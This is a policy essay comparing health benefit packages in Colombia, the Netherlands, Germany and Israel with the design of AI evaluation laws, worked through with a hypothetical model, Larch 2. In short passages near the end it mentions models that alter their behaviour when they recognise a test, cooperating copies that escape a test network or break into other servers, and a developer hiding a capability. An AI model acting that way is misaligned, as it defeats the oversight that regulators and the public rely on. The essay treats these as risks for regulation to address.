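Colombia reformed its health system in 1993 and gave insurers a list of services to cover. People in formal jobs had one package, and poorer people, whose insurance the state subsidised, had a smaller one.

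Patients could get around both lists through the constitution, which lets anyone whose fundamental rights are at risk file a *tutela*, a simple claim that a judge must decide within ten days. *How Do Courts Set Health Policy?* cites the ombudsman's count of 328,191 health claims between 1999 and 2005, of which judges granted about 80%. By 2008 there were about 90,000 claims a year. Most rulings settled only one person's case, so the next patient who needed the same drug had to sue as well.

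Judges ordered unlisted care for people who could not afford it when, for example, a refusal would threaten their lives. But the ombudsman repeatedly found that more than half of the claims were for listed care that insurers had refused or delayed, so a longer list could not have prevented those claims.

Colombia's government generally had to reimburse insurers for the unlisted care that judges ordered, so the list no longer controlled spending. By 2010 these payments exceeded 2 trillion pesos a year, or about $1 billion. *Regional and inter-regional economic rules and the enforcement of the right* describes the objection of the country's economic authorities, who saw health care as a goal the state should pursue as its means allowed. The Constitutional Court held that judges could step in when the state failed to fund basic needs.

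In July 2008 the court tried to deal with the causes of the claims. In ruling T-760, which combined 22 cases, it ordered the government to update the package regularly and give both groups the same one. The government extended the fuller package to all children by 2010 and to everyone by 2012.

A 2015 law then reversed the default, so public money must now pay for any health service unless it meets one of a few grounds for exclusion. The grounds include being mainly cosmetic, lacking evidence of safety or effectiveness, still being experimental, and being available only abroad. The health ministry has to justify each exclusion in a public procedure with expert advice, and its first list, in 2017, contained only a few dozen services. A judge can still order an excluded service in exceptional cases.

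The number of claims fell at first after the 2008 ruling. From 2015 it rose again and passed its earlier level, according to *Right to health in Colombia*. In 2018 there were 44 claims for every 10,000 insured people, or about 200,000 in total. The only large drop came during the pandemic, probably because of the lockdowns.

Claims also rise when more people know their rights and expect to win, so these figures do not prove that the new law failed. But giving patients a right to every service that is not excluded did not ensure that they received those services. A woman can still wait months to see a cancer specialist if her insurer has no appointments available, even though nobody disputes that she is entitled to one.

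The law also did not settle who would pay. Insurers receive a fixed sum per member for a defined set of services, so a kind of list remained within the open package. The state reimbursed insurers separately for other services until 2020, when it replaced most of those payments with budgets set in advance. In January 2025, the Constitutional Court found that the fixed sum per member was too low.

### The Dutch open criterion

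Dutch residents must buy health insurance from competing private insurers, which must all offer the same basic package. The law describes most of the package in broad terms, such as the care that medical specialists normally provide. A treatment within one of these areas qualifies if it is part of "established medical science and medical practice", as *Broadening the application of health technology assessment in the Netherlands* puts it. The package can therefore change as medicine does, without a decision by the health minister. Prescription drugs from a pharmacy are an exception and are covered only if they are on a closed list.

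Most new services enter the Dutch benefit package without formal assessment, according to *Case-studies of displacement effects in Dutch hospital care*. The National Health Care Institute assesses some services for necessity, effectiveness, cost-effectiveness and feasibility, but a poor result on one criterion does not automatically exclude a service. In 2006 a government advisory body proposed a firmer limit of €80,000 for each additional year of life in good health.

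*Should new health technology be available only for patients able and willing* contrasts the Netherlands with Belgium, whose list shows exactly what insurance covers. In the Netherlands, each insurer makes the first decision about coverage through its contracts with hospitals. Two patients with the same legal entitlement may therefore find that only one of their insurers has a contract for a new operation.

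An open criterion can also let in treatments that don't work. Dutch pain clinics used heat to disable nerves in patients with chronic back pain, and insurers paid for it. In three Dutch trials published in 2017, with 681 patients in total, adding the procedure to an exercise programme brought no clinically important improvement.

Cost put more pressure on the open criterion than doubts about evidence did. Until 2015, insurers automatically covered every newly approved hospital drug. The government then introduced the "coverage lock" for the most expensive ones. While a drug is in the lock, the basic package does not cover it, the Institute assesses it and the ministry may negotiate a lower price. *Preparing for the EU HTA Regulation* gives the thresholds for 2024. A drug entered the lock if it was expected to cost more than €20 million a year in total, or at least €50,000 per patient and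 more than €10 million in total. Of two drugs that each cost €12 million in total, one for 200 patients at €60,000 each would have entered the lock, but one for 400 patients at €30,000 each would not.

The government had tightened the rule over time. *The reimbursement for expensive medicines* reports, in a study of nusinersen, a drug for a rare muscle-wasting disease, that the threshold for total cost was once €40 million. European regulators approved nusinersen in mid-2017, and Dutch insurance began to cover it for young children in August 2018. Most older patients had to wait until 2020, when the package began to cover it for them on condition that researchers collect more evidence.

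### Cost, delay and who decides

Experience in these countries partly supports the common view that closed lists control costs but lag behind medical practice, while open criteria keep up with practice but leave insurers, doctors or courts to decide what is covered.

Israel is the best evidence for the claim about cost, because the committee cannot spend more than its budget. Colombia also had a closed list, but its spending on unlisted care rose sharply because judges could overrule the list. A list therefore controls cost only if its exclusions are enforced. The Dutch government controlled the cost of new hospital drugs by closing part of an open package.

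Under the rules in Israel and in German outpatient care, even a successful request takes many months. The effect of this lag on patients is harder to establish. Delaying access to an effective drug harms patients, but the same delay would have protected people from the brain stents. The German studies counted unproven technologies in hospitals and did not estimate how many patients gained or lost from early access.

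There is good evidence that open packages adopt new services quickly, at least in German hospitals. However, most of the technologies in the German sample arrived before any good trial, so keeping up with medical practice did not mean keeping up with evidence.

Open criteria leave much of the decision to hospitals in Germany and to insurers in the Netherlands. In Colombia, though, people began filing large numbers of court claims under the closed list and continued after the 2015 law. Easy access to judges and unreliable insurers probably explain these claims better than the type of package does.

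Comparisons between these four countries are weak evidence because the countries also differ in wealth, courts and insurance markets. A fairer test could compare Germany's two rules, using methods that both hospitals and practices can provide. Dreger and Eckhardt's studies cover only hospitals, so they cannot show how much sooner hospital patients received such a method than practice patients did, or whether getting it sooner made them better off.

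## What benefit packages suggest for the design of evaluation requirements

People who write about AI regulation often borrow from other fields. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) and the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* draw on drug approval. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce the harm their customers cause, and argues that they could do so for frontier AI if governments helped. Nobody seems to have compared evaluation requirements with health benefit packages, so this comparison rests only on their shared structure. In both fields, a legislature wants to guarantee a minimum while the technology changes faster than the law, so somebody has to fill in the details and deal with cases they don't cover.

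| Health insurance | AI evaluation | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Categories of care | Risk areas | The four systemic risks in the EU code |
| Benchmark plan | Reference set of tests | China's question banks and pass marks |
| Medical necessity | A reviewer's judgement about one model | METR's decision not to rely on its own figures for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| External review | Appeal against a reviewer's decision | The hearing a developer could request under the FRONTIER Act |
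| Annual revision | Scheduled update of the tests | China's monthly updates to question banks |
| List of exclusions | Releases that the law prohibits | The Future of Life Institute's proposed ban on the most dangerous systems |

Some of these matches are loose. Insurers already sell benchmark plans and know how to price them, but officials have no established set of AI tests to adopt. Medical necessity also has a broader use than its row suggests. Insurers can use it to refuse a listed service, but the Institute of Medicine's *Defining the EHB* (2012) explains that they also use it to decide whether to cover services that a policy neither lists nor excludes. This lets insurers respond to new treatments before anyone updates the list, and AI reviewers would need similar freedom to respond to new capabilities.

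### Broad categories in the statute, tests below it

Congress wrote ten broad categories of care into the Affordable Care Act, so states could later expand coverage of medicines for opioid addiction without a new federal law. An AI statute could likewise name the risks and leave the tests to regulations or technical standards.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is less flexible about which systems it covers. According to Biometric Update, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. If developers learned to build equally capable models with half the computation, some dangerous models might go untested while Congress debated. Legislators' own concerns can also change quickly. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that Trahan was already reworking the FRONTIER Act four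 months after introducing it. Under her new version, developers would also face disclosure rules and audits covering recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop its own successors largely without people.

Broad categories still need detailed contents. The Institute of Medicine's *Updating the EHB* (2012) recommends making the benefit package more specific over time, because most treatments work for some people but not others. "Ambulatory care", for example, might become an annual doctor's visit to monitor high blood pressure. AI tests also work better for some models than for others, so "a test of cyber risk" could become "an attack on a simulated network, with safeguards off, for any model that can use software tools".

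California may adopt a similar division of labour. In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for the state to set baseline standards instead of leaving them to companies (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). Licensed IVOs would then turn those standards into testing procedures (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). The legislature would have to approve the plan.

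California has also enacted a version of SB 813, its bill on independent verifiers. A California State Assembly analysis, written before the bill's final passage, describes a commission that would publish minimum standards for compliance with state law and more demanding standards based on emerging best practice. Officials could use the more demanding standards to see which tests work before making them part of the compulsory minimum.

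### A date and a budget for revision

The Affordable Care Act requires periodic review of its required benefits but sets no date, and many policies sold in 2026 still follow plans designed in 2014. An AI law should set a date for reviewing its required evaluations, probably no more than a year after the last review, because the length of task that models can finish may grow eightfold in a year. A serious incident or a surprising test result should trigger an earlier revision.

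The date will have little effect if nobody has the money to build new tests. Israel sets aside funds each year for additions to its health basket, and an AI law could raise money from developers. If maintaining the list cost $20 million a year, as in the earlier invented example, developers would have to pay about $1.7 million for each of twelve releases. California's recommendations include a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to auditors, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The surcharge would fund public computing, but a similar one could fund test revisions.

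Officials also have to remove old tests. The Institute of Medicine's committee proposed that an updated benefit package should cost no more than the existing package would cost in the following year, so officials would have to cut something to make room for an expensive addition. In AI, the equivalent could be a limit on testing time. If the law allowed 60 days in total, officials adding a three-week trial would have to run it alongside the other tests or drop one. Without a limit, each new test might look worthwhile by itself while the whole review gradually stretched to six months. With a limit, officials might keep ten quick quizzes and drop the uplift trial, so they should have to explain what each test adds to the others.

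### Experts and the officials who can overrule them

The US Preventive Services Task Force can add free preventive services to most Americans' insurance, but the health secretary can block its recommendations. An AI law could give a panel of experts similar power to add required safety tests, and state from the start who can overrule the panel. For example, a new test might take effect 90 days after the panel adopted it, unless a named official blocked it within 30 days and published the reasons.

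The official should have some power to intervene, because experts make mistakes, as OpenAI did when it recommended SWE-bench Pro. But an official might block a test because a favoured company would fail it. Requiring the official to publish reasons would make that harder.

Germany's Federal Joint Committee needs a two-thirds majority to exclude a hospital method. If an AI panel needed the same majority to drop any test, useless benchmarks could stay on the list for years. It would be better to require two-thirds only when dropping a test would leave a risk with no test.

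The experts also have to be independent of the developers. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. Under California's recommendations, the state could revoke the licence of an auditor that was not independent enough. It would also consider assigning auditors to developers, much as the researchers did with factory auditors in Gujarat. Panel members who hoped to work for the developers later would feel the same pressure, so the rules on conflicts of interest should cover them too.

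### Exceptions with deadlines and reasons

An American patient who asks for external review normally gets a decision within 45 days, or 72 hours in an urgent case. Decisions on exceptions to a list of AI tests need similar deadlines. A developer may want to replace a listed test that doesn't suit its model, and a reviewer may want to add one that isn't on the list. Either should have to give written reasons.

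The rules on medical necessity suggest what reasons a reviewer should give for wanting an unlisted test. The Institute of Medicine compared two influential definitions of medical necessity, one from a Stanford research team and one from a legal settlement between insurers and 900,000 doctors. Both address who decides, the medical purpose, the type and amount of care, the evidence, and the value compared with alternatives. Similarly, the reviewer could have to show that she has the authority to ask for the test, name the risk, state how much testing she wants, give evidence that the risk is plausible, and explain why a cheaper test would not do.

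The committee also described a federal appeals court ruling on the burden of proof. If an insurer presents enough evidence that a treatment is unnecessary in the usual case, the patient and her doctor have to show why she is different. An AI law could similarly presume that a model that passed the listed tests is acceptable unless the reviewer shows how it differs from the models the tests were designed for. Developers would gain some certainty, but the rule would be fair to the public only if the reviewer had enough access to the model to find such differences.

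Exceptions should also lead to changes in the list, so that developers do not each have to argue the same point, as Colombian patients did in court. An AI reviewer should publish each exception and treat similar models the same way, and the expert panel should consider those exceptions when it next revises the list. The Institute of Medicine's committee wanted its proposed advisory council to study patients' appeals for much the same purpose. Similarly, California's plan would require the state's Office of Emergency Services to investigate and update its safety guidance after each emergency order to shut down a model, according to UA.News.

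### What silence means

Germany's opposite rules for hospitals and doctors' practices show how much depends on the default for a new treatment. An evaluation law also needs a default for new capabilities. A closed benefit package keeps new treatments out, but a closed list of tests lets new capabilities through because none of the tests covers them. A legislature that wants the caution of a closed benefit package therefore has to add a rule for models with capabilities that the list does not cover.

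Omissions in a test report can also be ambiguous, as they were in many employers' insurance documents. If a report does not mention cooperation between copies of a model, readers cannot tell whether the evaluators looked for it. The law could require every report to list the capabilities that the developer knows about but nobody has tested.

The default can differ between releases. The Netherlands covers most new care automatically but holds back the most expensive hospital drugs during a review. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes how the FDA similarly requires more testing and monitoring for riskier and more novel products. An AI law could allow a model with an untested capability onto the market if the developer ran it on its own servers and could withdraw it, but require explicit approval to publish the weights. The same distinction could determine what happens when a reviewer misses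 a deadline. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists safeguards for irreversible releases as a separate gap from pre-release safety evidence.

### Where the comparison fails

Lobbying over evaluation lists differs from lobbying over benefit lists because evaluations require proof from companies, whereas benefits give people a service. Patients and drug companies usually want officials to add benefits, so officials soon hear what is missing. AI developers pay for any new test and may lose sales while it runs, so most of their lobbying will probably oppose additions. This makes a fixed revision date and clear rules on overruling experts even more important in AI than in health. The evidence that closed lists control spending is much less relevant to AI, except as a reason to limit testing time.

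Patients also notice when their insurance leaves something out. In Colombia, the government learned from hundreds of thousands of court claims where people were not getting care. But a hospital about to suffer a cyberattack cannot know that the law failed to require a test. An exceptions route is still useful in AI, but it will not uncover missing tests if it relies on complaints, so someone must have a duty to look for them. California's recommendations would shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Whistleblowers might reveal a gap early, but most incident reports will arrive after something has gone wrong.

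A drug works the same whether or not officials decide to cover it, but developers can tune a model to a test, and some models change their behaviour when they recognise one, according to the International AI Safety Report (2026). Insurers are a closer parallel because they adapt to coverage rules. An insurer that has to cover cancer care can still discourage sick customers by leaving certain specialists out of its network.

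The law can still name broad risks such as biological weapons, because a developer cannot train a model to beat a whole category. Officials can publish the test methods and pass marks, but they have to keep many of the questions secret. They also have to replace tests more often than a health system replaces benefits, because a test may become useless once developers have trained on it, while a treatment that worked in 2014 usually still works.

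Germany accepts weaker evidence for patients who have a life-threatening illness and no standard treatment, which is reasonable because the patient who takes the risk may also benefit. An AI developer that asks for an exception because a delay would ruin its business has a weaker claim, since it would keep the profits while a mistake would mainly harm third parties. Deadlines and written reasons are still worth having, but an appeal should include someone who can argue for the public. Hospitals that need a model to find flaws in their software may have a better claim to early access than the model's developer.

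Finally, mistakes in AI may be irreversible. When Germany restricted stents for narrowed arteries in the brain, it could at least protect future patients. The Institute of Medicine's committee wanted to leave room for "coverage with evidence development", in which an insurer pays for a promising treatment while researchers collect data on it. A limited release on the developer's own servers could work the same way. This approach would not work for published weights, or for a capability so dangerous that one day of misuse could cause a disaster. In those cases, refusing by default is much easier to justify.

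### A model that works in groups

Suppose the developer of Larch has trained a successor, Larch 2, that passes every test on the list. But several hundred copies of it can divide a project among themselves and work on it for weeks. The developer's staff have used 300 copies to rewrite a payroll system in three weeks. After the attack on Hugging Face, this scenario is plausible. In IBM's *What a new global AI safety report means for enterprise* (2026), Francesca Rossi, who leads the company's work on responsible AI, says failures now tend to happen between components rather than inside a single model.

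Under a closed list, the developer submits Larch 2 on 1 March. An accredited laboratory has until 20 March to finish the tests, each of which examines a single copy for up to eight hours. Officials then have until 31 March to check that the file is complete. They may have heard about the payroll project, but they have no power to ask for a test of group work. The developer releases Larch 2 on 1 April. Officials next revise the list on 1 January, nine months later. In the meantime, a customer might give 300 copies a difficult task, and the copies might break into another company's servers to finish it. If nothing like that happens, the closed list will have put a useful product on sale quickly and at little cost.

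Under open approval, the developer submits a safety case on 1 March, and the reviewer has until 15 March to ask for more evidence. She reads about the payroll project and asks for a trial with 300 copies. Nobody has built such a trial, so she and the developer have until 5 April to agree on a design. The trial runs until 26 April, and she has to decide by 10 May. She might approve Larch 2 on the condition that no customer runs more than 20 cooperating copies.

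This could go wrong in several ways. The developer might leave the payroll project out of its safety case, or the reviewer might be too busy to see why it matters. She could keep asking for new trials, because no rule determines which result is good enough. A colleague might approve a rival's model without the limit of 20 copies. If the law allowed automatic release after 60 days, Larch 2 could go on sale on 30 April, four days after the trial ended and before anyone had properly analysed the results.

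The third design combines a minimum list with a duty to examine novel capabilities, much like the FAA's special conditions for unusual aircraft. The duty begins when the developer's staff notice the group work, on 10 January in this example.

| Step | Who acts | Deadline | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the new capability | Developer | 17 January | Staff think of it as an ordinary improvement. |
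| Decide whether it is novel and design a test | An IVO that the government has assigned | 7 February | The IVO has too little access or expertise. |
| Decide any appeal by the developer | Expert panel | 21 February | The panel weakens the test to avoid a delay. |
| Run the listed tests and the three-week group trial | Accredited laboratory and IVO | 20 March | The copies recognise the trial, or get out of the test network. |
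| Decide on release and publish reasons | Regulator | 31 March | The regulator runs out of time. |
| Decide whether every developer must run a group test | Expert panel | 30 June | The new test covers this kind of cooperation but misses the next. |

If the regulator missed the 31 March deadline, the developer could offer Larch 2 on its own servers under whatever limits the IVO had recommended, but it could not publish the weights.

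Larch 2 could go on sale on 1 April, the same day as under the closed list, because the extra work started in January. If the staff had noticed the group work only on 10 March, the same steps would have taken until about the end of May. If nobody had noticed it, or if the developer had not reported it, Larch 2 would have passed as it did under the closed list. The developer should therefore face a serious penalty for hiding a capability, and the IVO should be able to look for new capabilities itself.

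Much also depends on how the law defines "novel". Germany's special procedure for high-risk devices, which requires a new scientific concept, covered few methods in its early years. Under a similar requirement, Larch 2's developer could argue that a group is just many copies of a model that has already passed. The law could avoid this by defining a capability as novel if the model, alone or in a group, could finish a kind of project that its predecessor could not, and the listed tests would not have revealed this. This definition would also cover many harmless improvements, so the IVO would need to be able to clear most reports within a few days.
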